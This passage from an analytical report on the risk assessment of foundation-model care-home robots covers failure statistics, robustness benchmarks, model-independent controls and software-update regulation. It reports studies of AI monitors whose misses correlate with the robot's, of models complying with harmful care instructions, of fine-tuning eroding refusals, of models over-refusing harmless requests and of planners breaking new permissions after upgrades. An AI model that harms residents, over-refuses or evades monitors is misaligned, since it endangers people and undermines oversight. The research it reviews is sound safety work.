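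The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) warns that unrealistically low estimates of the probability of software failure can lead manufacturers to choose the wrong controls. It advises setting that probability to 1 where a worst case is appropriate. This works well for the bath taps. If the analyst assumes that the model always commands scalding water, P1 becomes the probability that the mixing valve fails to block it, which engineers know how to estimate. The robot's arm has no such simple barrier. If the analyst assumed that the arm always moves wrongly, almost every task near a resident would be unacceptable, so the manufacturer has to measure how often the arm moves wrongly.

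Counting failures makes more sense for a robot than for a pump's software. The robot's cameras almost never record the same scene twice, and some models use random numbers as the starting point for generating each movement. The robot's failures therefore look more like chance events, although their rate still depends on where and how people use it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot runs n baths without an accident. If the true probability of an accident is p per bath, and the baths are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

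(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same rule gives the 3,000 test requests needed to show that a robot wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The rule works for hours as well as baths. To show that the robots cause at most one serious harm per million hours, the manufacturer needs 3 million hours without one. The care home's fleet works 8,000 hours a day, so this would take 375 days. If one serious harm occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days. This target is not very strict, because a fleet that just met it would seriously harm about three people a year. Civil aviation sometimes requires less than one failure per billion hours, according to the Johner Institute, and this fleet would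 need about 1,000 years to demonstrate that. The institute notes that manufacturers usually reach such low rates through hardware measures such as redundancy.

A manufacturer is unlikely to run 1,000 robots in care homes for a year before its first sale, so much of this evidence would have to come from paying customers. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That seems reasonable for a robot that delivers newspapers, but much less so for one that bathes residents, because the first sign of a problem could be a death.

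Splitting P into P1 and P2 makes the testing much more practical. To show directly that at most 1 bath in a million causes a scald, the fleet would have to give 3 million baths without a scald, which would take 750 days. To show that at most 1 bath in 10,000 is dangerously hot, the robots need to run only 30,000 baths without overheating one, and they can do this with a thermometer in the water and no person in the tub. Fifty robots in a test building could finish in a month at 20 baths a day each. The manufacturer would then estimate P2 from research on burns and from what the home knows about its residents. But the robot's actual rate of overheating has to be well below 1 in 10,000 for it to have a good chance of passing, because a robot that overheats exactly 1 bath in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure.

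ARC, the proposal to authorise each robot for one task at one site, sets a trial too short to show that a robot meets the intervention threshold. Eide and Holt would let a robot work more independently after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. By the same arithmetic, even zero interventions in 400 hours give a 95% upper bound of 3/400 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours, which is three times the threshold. ARC also allows one intervention in the 400 hours, so a robot with a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours would pass about one time in five. Showing a rate no higher than 0.25 per 100 hours with 95% confidence would take 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 150 eight-hour days for one robot.

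All these bounds hold only if future use resembles the test. A trial from March to September includes no midwinter evenings, when many residents may ask for hotter water. The measured rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a robot overheats 1 bath in 100,000 in bright bathrooms but 1 in 1,000 in dim ones. If 1% of the test baths are in dim bathrooms, the measured rate will be about 1 in 50,000. In a care home where 20% of the baths are in dim bathrooms, the same robot will overheat about 1 in 4,800. A software update can also make the old evidence unreliable.

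### How much performance falls in new conditions

Researchers have measured how changed conditions affect robot models, mostly in simulation. Many use LIBERO, a standard set of tasks in which a simulated arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied these tasks by changing the lighting, rewording the instructions, and adding or moving objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer model, ABot-M0, on the same variations. The table shows how often four models completed their tasks.

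| Model | Standard tasks | Changed lighting | Reworded instructions | Changed object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.9% | 79.1% |

ABot-M0 performs best, especially when the lighting changes. But across all 10,030 variations, which also include new camera angles and starting positions, it failed 20% of the time, compared with 3% on the standard tasks. If overheated baths increased in the same proportion, the care home's 1.5 scalds a year would become about 9. This is only an illustration, because the failures here are uncompleted tasks, most of which would hurt nobody.

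A good score can also hide a hazard. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, but Fei and colleagues found that on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When they changed some requests, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry on with the original task. A care home robot with this fault might bring a resident her usual drink after a nurse had asked for a different one.

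Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested a wider range of problems. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including shadows, blurred images, delayed movements and distracting text. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The models differed much more than these averages show. Distracting text in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate almost to zero, while several other models kept more than 60% of their normal success rate.

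*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, such as the position of a camera or the wear on its gripper pads. Average success across eight models fell from 93% to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Extra training on altered images did not help with faults that weren't visible in the camera images, such as poor calibration between the camera and the arm.

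The two benchmarks gave conflicting results for errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. In LIBERO-MOR, these errors reduced every model's success by roughly half or more, but in LIBERO-RIG they had almost no effect on average, even though both benchmarks tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The size of the errors or the test setup may explain the difference. Either way, a manufacturer shouldn't copy a robustness figure from a benchmark into its risk file.

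Results on real robots are also mixed:

- In *Mask World Model* (2026), the best model succeeded in 56% of trials under changed lighting and 43% with objects in new colours.
- In *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026), a new training method raised success from 53% to 70% under changed lighting, and from 50% to 63% with distracting objects.
- In *WLA³* (2026), a new model averaged 82% across changes in object placement, lighting and background, about 16 points more than π0.5.

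These are research models, and a commercial robot tuned for one building should do better. But the experiments are far too small to measure rare accidents. *Mask World Model* used 80 trials for each kind of change. Even 80 successes out of 80 would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 4%.

Some changes that look trivial to a person can also make a model fail completely. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that swapping the positions of two objects in simulation reduced success to 0% on all five tasks. A manufacturer should therefore test each condition the operational domain allows separately, and report the worst result as well as the average. If the robot fails in dim bathrooms, the manufacturer can require better lighting or exclude those rooms.

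### Benefit to whom?

If the estimate of 1.5 scalds a year is right, only a benefit to health or better management of patients can justify that risk under ISO 14971. The factors in FDA guidance on benefit and risk also include how large and likely the benefit is, how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives patients have and how much risk they would accept. This approach suits a pacemaker because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit and has usually agreed to the operation.

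Folding laundry has no direct health benefit, but it saves labour, and the operator could argue that carers will spend the freed time with residents. Rachman and colleagues imagine this in their 2036 care home, where staff have time to chat, help people enjoy their meals and watch their moods. This could arguably count as better patient management. But residents only benefit if the operator keeps the staff. If it cuts a shift instead, the operator saves money and the residents still live with a heavy machine in the corridor. The manufacturer has to judge the benefit before sale and does not control staffing, so it should count the freed time as a benefit only if the operator commits to spending it on residents.

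A patient can decline a pacemaker, but a resident who objects to the robot may still encounter it. Carers and visitors are also exposed to it, and some residents with dementia may be unable to understand the risk well enough to consent to it.

One verdict probably cannot cover every task, either. If the manufacturer weighs the combined risks of many tasks against their combined benefits, a very beneficial task can make up for a dangerous one. Suppose the robot scalds 1.5 people a year when giving baths and another 2 when carrying hot drinks. The manufacturer could argue that regular baths do enough good to justify all 3.5 scalds, even though stopping the robot from carrying hot drinks would prevent 2 of them and keep the full benefit of the baths.

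The manufacturer should therefore check that each task justifies its own risk before evaluating the total. The total also needs its own limit, which van Vroonhoven notes can differ from the limits for individual risks. When a product has both medical and non-medical functions, the FDA also asks whether the non-medical ones could make the medical ones less safe. For example, a robot that leaves a laundry basket beside the bath makes bathing more dangerous, even if it folded the laundry safely.

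### Setting the limit

Under machinery law, a designer has to reduce risks as far as the state of the art allows, and can't justify the risk of a crushed hand by showing that the press is useful. Medical device rules can be similarly strict. Van Vroonhoven notes that some local regulations require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible.

Machinery standards also provide some numerical targets. ISO 13849-1 rates the safety-related parts of control systems by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, for instance, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. These ratings apply to functions such as an emergency stop, whose parts have known failure rates, not to the foundation model.

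The machinery approach is better for laundry because it protects residents without requiring anyone to invent a health benefit. It is less useful where no state of the art exists, such as recognising which residents shouldn't have a warm bath. Its contact force limits also come largely from pain tests on healthy adults, so they may be too high for someone with brittle bones.

The manufacturer could instead compare the robot with the carers who do the same job now. Families are likely to make this comparison anyway, and it discourages regulators from demanding perfection. The home could put the same thermometer in 30,000 baths run by carers and count how many are dangerously hot, rather than wait years for scald statistics.

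A fair comparison has to include the carer's other work, because a carer who runs a bath may also notice that the resident has a new bruise or seems confused. It also has to match the intended use. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA would consider comparing either the device alone or the device and clinician together. Baths that a nurse checks would therefore need a separate comparison from baths that nobody checks.

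Averages can also hide differences in risk between residents. Suppose carers scald three residents a year, spread across the whole home, while the robots scald two, neither of whom can feel heat. The robots are safer overall but may be more dangerous for residents who can't feel heat, who most need protection. The manufacturer should compare results for these residents separately, even though the smaller numbers will make the comparison less certain.

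The three approaches work best together. Machinery rules can set the minimum for collisions, trapped fingers and emergency stops in every task. For tasks that carers already do, the robot should also be at least as safe as the carers. The manufacturer should then weigh health benefits only against risks that no practicable control can reduce further. The 1.5 scalds a year would probably fail the last step, however much residents enjoy their baths, because a second temperature cut-off on the taps is cheap and would prevent many scalds.

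## Do risk controls hold when the model chooses the action?

A second temperature cut-off on the bath taps works even if the model misjudges how hot a ninety-year-old's bath should be. Few controls on a generalist robot are that independent of the model. ISO 14971 ranks safer design above protective measures, and protective measures above safety information, partly because each step down relies more on somebody noticing the danger and reacting correctly. In a robot, that task often falls to the model. A useful test of any control is therefore whether it still prevents the harm when the model picks the worst action available.

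### Safer design

The bath taps pass this test easily. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive tells care homes to keep water at or below 44°C wherever a vulnerable resident could immerse their whole body, usually with a thermostatic mixing valve. The valve closes off the hot supply as the mixed water warms up, whatever temperature the model selects. It has to be at the bath because the stored water must stay dangerously hot. Legionella bacteria grow in lukewarm water, so the same regulator wants hot water stored at 60°C or more.

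The operator can change other parts of the building in the same way. A lock keeps the robot out of the medicine room. If the taps open only while a carer's key is in them, the robot can't fill a bath and leave a confused resident alone with the water. This stops working if a busy carer starts leaving the key in the tap.

The manufacturer can also make the robot's body less dangerous. Halving the arm's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever the model commands. Small motors and slipping clutches limit how hard the arm can push. Sinha and colleagues add that soft materials reduce the consequences of control failures that nobody can entirely prevent. These limits make the robot less useful, since a slow, weak robot can't carry much laundry. They also protect against fractures better than against falls, because a very light push can topple a frail person.

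### Overriding a dangerous movement

A protective measure lets the model choose a movement but can change it before the motors act. One well-studied safety filter of this kind uses a control barrier function. An engineer defines a safety margin, h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. A separate controller then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the model's command breaks this rule, the controller substitutes the closest command that doesn't.

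Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a resident, so h is her distance from the robot minus 0.5 metres, and α is 1 per second. If she stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away. At half a metre it can't come any closer. The calculation doesn't depend on why the model chose a movement, so it works as well for a foundation model as for a conventional program.

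Whether the filter works depends on the measurements and on what the resident does. If she is 0.8 metres away and walks towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 0.3 metres per second, and a small bathroom may not have room for that. If the filter takes her position from the same frozen camera as the model, both will be wrong, so the filter needs its own sensor. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SafeLoop* that such filters need explicit constraints and a reliable measurement of the robot's situation, which are hard to get from camera images. When the robot has to hand the resident a towel, limits on speed and force have to replace the distance rule.

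*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, describes a layered approach to safety, with reasoning about meaning at the top and physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance, below it. The physical systems act "when needed". If the model decides when they are needed, they can fail along with the model, so a filter should check every command.

### The same movement with a different meaning

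A resident who has trouble swallowing can choke on ordinary tea, so her carers thicken it. The robot would deliver thickened or ordinary tea with the same movement, at the same speed and to the same distance from her. Any limit on force or distance that allows one delivery also allows the other, which is why these limits miss semantic hazards.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, studied this problem with pairs of tasks that need similar movements but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four robot models on safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The team then ran one model, π0, on a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless stand-ins for the other hazards. The table shows how often it completed each task. "Refusal training" means adding training examples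 in which the robot begins a dangerous task and then withdraws.

| Task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throw things away, including valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
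| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training worked very well here and did not lower average success on the safe tasks. The last column represents two dangerous completions in 500 attempts (100 per task), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. But the refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how the training would handle hazards the trainers didn't think of. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that were hard to tell apart, and thickened and ordinary tea could easily be such a pair.

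Completion rates can also make a clumsy robot look cautious. In simulation, before refusal training, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but came close to completing 61%. It probably fumbled the last step in many of the tasks it didn't complete. A manufacturer should therefore count how often the robot comes close to causing harm, as well as how often it causes harm.

### Monitors and rollback

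Refusal training still relies on the model, though it may look like safer design in a risk file. An independent monitor is a second system that watches the robot and can stop it, but to recognise the wrong tea, it has to understand roughly as much as the robot does. Sinha and colleagues write that such guardrails may need to be "safety generalists", which usually means using another foundation model.

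Chen and colleagues tested a model as a judge that could stop the robot before it took an irreversible action. The model detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of the hazards to people, and about three quarters of the chemical and food hazards, but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a ring. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

On average the judge caught 77% of the hazards. If a robot attempted something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 requests and the judge's misses were independent of the robot's mistakes, a dangerous action would get past the judge in about 1 of every 4,300 requests. But two models trained on similar data may well miss the same hazards, and then the judge would reduce the risk much less. *LEASH* (2026), a proposed safety layer for robots run by AI agents, has a related weakness because its planner and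 three safety gates share one safety policy. A hazard that the policy leaves out could get past all three gates.

A monitor also has to give its warning in time. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, ran three models on 34,912 recorded frames from mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe or unsafe, but InternVL often gave better early warnings. For a robot near a resident, a slightly less accurate monitor may be better if it leaves time to brake. The experiment used recordings, so it did not test whether the warnings could stop a moving robot.

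*SafeLoop* does more than stop the robot. It predicts collisions and dropped objects, saves arm positions that seem safe, and moves the arm back to one of them when the predicted risk rises. The robot model then tries again, often with a different movement. This cut hazard rates by 56–75% across three models. For one of them, collisions and similar hazards fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, with almost no change in task success. That is a large improvement, but 5.7% would still be far too high in a bathroom. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that rollback can't undo irreversible changes and that a saved position has no formal guarantee of safety.

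### When an emergency stop is dangerous

Every filter or monitor needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Cutting the power works for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall over. If the humanoid stopped correcting its balance and behaved like a stiff pole with its weight 0.9 metres above the floor, a lean of 1 degree would grow to about 20 degrees in just over a second. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, compared with 40 joules for a large robot's swinging arm.

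The robot could instead kneel or sit down before the power goes off. Machinery standards allow a controlled stop of this kind, but the motors, battery and balance software must work for a few more seconds, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. The robot also needs clear floor space. A resident leaning on its arm may lose her support even in a controlled stop.

A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of this. The care home's draft operational domain excludes stairs, so the operator would give up little by choosing wheels. But even when a robot stops safely, processes it has already started can continue. If it freezes while the taps are running, the bath keeps filling, so the taps should close automatically unless they keep receiving a signal that all is well.

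### Written instructions to the model

A written instruction to the model, such as "never carry medicines", is as weak a control as a warning in the manual, because it works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used part of ASIMOV-2.0 to measure how well models follow written safety limits. They gave each model a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked it to point to the objects it could safely lift. Across 164 cases, the leading models of September 2025 broke the limits 38.6% to 75% of the time. Yet the best of them identified the likely injury in more than 90% of written accident scenarios.

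Those figures predate Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026 together with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that it also covers limits on load and reach, and decisions to stop or continue. The paper finds gaps in current benchmarks' coverage, including faults that occur at a set moment and the timing of a real robot's whole response.

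*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models on benchmarks for following safety instructions and detecting people. The model also halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. In a test of identifying the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. A kettle pouring 50 millilitres a second would release about three tablespoons of boiling water in that time.

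Google DeepMind doesn't present any of this as a certified protective measure. Its earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, described stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including health care and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A manufacturer that used this model to control a robot that bathes people would be ignoring this warning.

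*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) describes the largest test of harmful requests in a care setting. Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an alarm. On average, the models' responses broke medical ethics principles 54.4% of the time, ranging from 6.3% to 98.1% across models. The models refused orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device less often than orders to commit obvious theft or destruction, probably because the former sound more like ordinary work.

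The average is a poor estimate of what a care home would get in late 2026, because it gives small models from 2024 the same weight as the best of early 2026, and the newer ones were generally safer. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The test examined only the robot's plans, not its movements. One language model judged all the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 by hand. The choice of model clearly matters, since the median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Privacy rules may lead care homes to choose open-weight models, which they can run without sending residents' data to another company.

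Nakao and Takemoto also tested written instructions as a remedy, reminding the 17 least safe models to be responsible once before the request and once after it. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one model began refusing 96.3% of harmless requests. Better models will follow instructions better, but people can also deliberately manipulate a robot through what it hears or sees, so a severe hazard needs at least one control that no input to the model can override.

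### A person watching the robot

Human supervision is independent of the model, and a good carer knows about the tea. But a carer or surgeon who only watches a reliable robot may miss its rare errors. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was distracted by a phone.

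The robot could instead call a person only when it is unsure, but then it has to judge correctly when to ask. *HiL Bench*, which doesn't involve robots, tested this on models from early 2026. They solved 75–89% of tasks when given all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask a person for it.

Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too often can overwhelm the people who answer. Suppose each call takes three minutes. If the robots call for help on about 1% of the fleet's 50,000 daily requests, the home needs about three full-time staff to answer them. The models in the health attendant study refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. If the robots called for help at that rate, the home would need about 37 full-time staff.

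Supervision is more reliable as one specific check at a known moment. A carer who has to measure the water and turn a key before the resident gets in knows what to do and when. The manufacturer can measure how well supervisors perform by planting errors when no resident is at risk, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. It should then use the measured catch rate in its risk estimate instead of assuming that a person in the room will notice.

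### Hazards that don't require trusting the model

The table applies the worst-action test to the care home.

| Hazard | Control that works whatever the model chooses | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scald from the bath taps | Mixing valve and a second cut-off | Hot water that the robot carries in |
| Blow or crushed hand | Light arm, weak motors, and a speed filter with its own sensor | A frail resident who falls after a light touch |
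| Robot falling on someone | Wheels and a low centre of mass | A resident who trips over a stopped robot |
| Drowning | Taps that need a carer's key | A carer who turns the key and leaves |
| Wrong medicine | Locked medicine room and fridge | Tablets on a bedside table |
| Robot ignoring an emergency | A call cord that alerts staff directly | A resident who can't reach the cord |
| Choking or allergic reaction | Keeping the robot away from food and drink | Everything, if the robot serves meals |

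Heat, force, speed and access can be limited from outside the model, which controls many of the ways someone can die in a bath. Failures to act are harder to control, because a filter can block a bad movement but can't make the robot fetch help. Semantic hazards, such as serving a resident the wrong cup, can be controlled from outside only by keeping the robot away from the objects involved. A manufacturer that wants its robot to serve tea therefore has to measure how often a resident gets the wrong cup despite checks by the robot, its monitor and the carers. Until that rate is low enough, carers should serve the residents who need their drinks thickened.

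## What happens when the software is updated?

If a manufacturer measures how often its robot serves the wrong cup and then installs a new version of the software, the measured rate may no longer hold. A pump maker may go years between major software changes, but a robot maker could have a new foundation model every few weeks.

### When a change needs permission

In the United States, a manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance must file a new notification before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets these criteria and keeps a written justification, which an FDA inspector may later dispute. Under 2017 FDA guidance, software makers should consider whether a change requires a new risk control, significantly alters clinical performance or could create a new risk of significant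 harm. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new notification. For Class III devices, the manufacturer files a supplement to its approval.

European law uses two similar terms, "significant change" and "substantial modification", for different purposes. If a device is still sold under a certificate from before the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change to its design or intended purpose ends its grace period. For the highest-risk devices certified under the new rules, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply "substantial modification" to changes that the manufacturer did not plan for in its original assessment. Under the machinery rules, the change must also create or increase a risk seriously enough to require new protective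 measures, and whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's duties. A care home that installed a different model on its robots could therefore legally become their manufacturer.

These rules work best for deliberate changes made at a specific time. Lenz notes that the FDA's quality rule requires manufacturers to verify a product again after a design change, but a generative device's performance can drift without one. Arnold & Porter list three sources of change that the FDA has in mind: the device maker's own updates, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by an outside model developer. The agency is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's internal records to FDA authorisation before each change.

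### Getting permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell an unsafe first version and promise to fix it later. FDA guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

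1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The **modification protocol** explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. If an update passes the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer records the results and installs the update without asking the regulator again. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes an earlier FDA draft that required the protocol to include the metrics, statistical analysis and performance targets.

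The final guidance includes a flowchart and six scenarios to help manufacturers decide whether a change falls within a plan, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. A competitor claiming that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared a later one. This limits how much devices can change across a chain of 510(k) comparisons without FDA review.

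Covington dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress had authorised them. One was for Caption Guidance, AI software that guides clinicians who aren't ultrasound specialists in moving the probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of product requires a protocol with metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing future changes. A plan suits this software well because the software does the same job in every version, and specialists can judge the pictures by the same standard each time.

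### A plan for the care home robot

The care home robot probably isn't a medical device, but its manufacturer could still write such a plan. The table shows a draft plan for one change, retraining the robot's grasp.

| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the grasp on the towels, clothes, glasses and other objects already in the operational domain, at most four times a year. The planner, the force limit and the list of objects stay the same. |
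| Protocol: data | Use grasps from a test building and from residents who have agreed. Keep a separate test set that the training team never sees. |
| Protocol: training | Change only the part of the model used for grasping, and mix old examples with the new ones. |
| Protocol: testing | Run 3,000 grasps without breaking an object or exceeding the force limit. Make 3,000 requests from outside the domain without a wrong acceptance. Check that no object has become clearly harder to grasp. |
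| Protocol: installation | Update ten robots at their charging docks and watch them for two weeks before updating the rest. Keep the old version on every robot. |
| Impact assessment | A firmer grip should drop fewer glasses but may break more, or pinch a resident's fingers as she takes them. Include handovers to an instrumented dummy hand in the 3,000 grasps. |

The plan should also limit how often the manufacturer may retrain the model and repeat the tests. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

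The next table sorts other changes by whether they could go into the plan.

| Change | Fits the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding more ways of asking for a towel | Yes | Same task, and the manufacturer can test it with new recordings |
| Lowering the maximum bath temperature from 40 to 39 degrees | Yes | Narrower limit, easy to verify |
| Fetching insulin pens | No | The operational domain excludes medicines |
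| Helping residents into the bath | No | New kind of task, with falls and fractures to analyse |
| A new base model | No | Nobody can list in advance what will behave differently |
| Each robot learning continuously from its residents | No | There is no fixed version to test |

Generalist robots fit the device process worst in the last two rows. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same problem for generative systems, which may evolve in ways that are hard to specify, while plans cover changes that a manufacturer can define beforehand. By November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate. ARC, the scheme for authorising each robot by task and site, also restricts robots more if they learn on the job.

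### Why a better grasp can affect the bath

The draft plan works only if the update changes the grasp and nothing else. In conventional software, an engineer can list the changed lines and trace which functions use them. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared numbers called weights, so training on one task can change the weights that another task uses.

For one small training step, the effect on an old task is approximately

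change in L_old ≈ −η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

L_old and L_new are the model's errors on the old and new tasks, and η is the step size. Each gradient (∇L) points in the direction in weight space that increases that task's error fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on the new task also improves performance on the old one. If they point in opposing directions, performance on the old task gets worse. A developer can calculate this only for old tasks it has examples of, and it may have none for requests that residents have not yet made.

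*LIBERO* (2023) reports that simulated robot arms retrained on one task after another learned each new task well but forgot much of what they had learned earlier. Replaying old examples during training reduced the forgetting but didn't eliminate it. *ChatVLA* (2025) reports that training on robot movements can overwrite links between images and words that a model had already learned. After such an update, the care home's robot could be better at gripping bottles but worse at telling bath oil from bleach.

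Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from around 5% to around 30%. This result comes from an old chatbot, but many robot planners are also fine-tuned language models.

An update doesn't always have side effects. The refusal training in *HazardArena* almost eliminated dangerous actions without lowering average success on the safe tasks. A developer can also freeze the main model and add a small set of weights that the robot uses only while grasping. Other tasks then use the same weights as before, though the robot may still leave an object in a different place for the next task. This design makes the change plan much more credible, because the manufacturer can show which behaviour an update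 could not have altered directly.

### Upgrades in the middle of a task

Even if the new version is safe, the robot's other software has to detect the change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark of whether people can keep robots under control. They ran 25 simulated household tasks and changed one of the robot's capabilities partway through, by installing a new version, altering its permissions or withdrawing it. A good system should detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, then continue or refuse. In the care home, an update might withdraw permission to use the hot tap while a robot is filling a bath.

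| System | Detected the upgrade | Violated the new permissions | Score for adapting its plan (0 to 1) | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that picks actions it judges feasible | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Planner that considers only task success | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| The same planner with permission and version checks | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |
| Planner that writes its own code | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |

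Three of the systems completed every task, so a manufacturer that measured only task completion would have seen no problem. The system with checks obeyed the new permissions but adapted its plan to them poorly and completed fewer tasks. At least with this design, then, upgrading safely makes the system less useful.

The experiment is small and somewhat artificial. Even a system with no violations in 25 upgrades could have a true violation rate of about 11%. Qin and colleagues built simplified imitations of two published planners instead of using the originals, and the versions without a way to recheck a plan could only score zero for adapting it. The team also develops the kind of checked system that did best. Most importantly for a robot maker, the benchmark tests whether software detects a new version or permission, not whether a retrained model now makes the robot grip too hard. The simplest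 precaution is to install updates only while a robot is docked with no task in progress, which the draft plan already requires.

### Starting the count again

Suppose the model changes every month, and nobody can show that the new version behaves like the old one. Only the hours since the last update then count. The fleet works

1,000 robots × 8 hours × 30 days = 240,000 hours

on each version. If no serious harm occurs in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/240,000, or 12.5 serious harms per million hours. At the fleet's 2.9 million hours a year, that is compatible with about 36 serious harms a year. To show a rate of at most one per million hours within a month, the fleet would need 12,500 robots. Updating every three months instead would bring the bound down to about 4.2 per million, which is better but still weak.

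The manufacturer can keep some of its evidence after an update. The mixing valve, the weak motors and the speed filter with its own sensor don't depend on the model, so tests of them remain valid as long as the update doesn't change their hardware or software. This is another reason to prefer controls outside the model.

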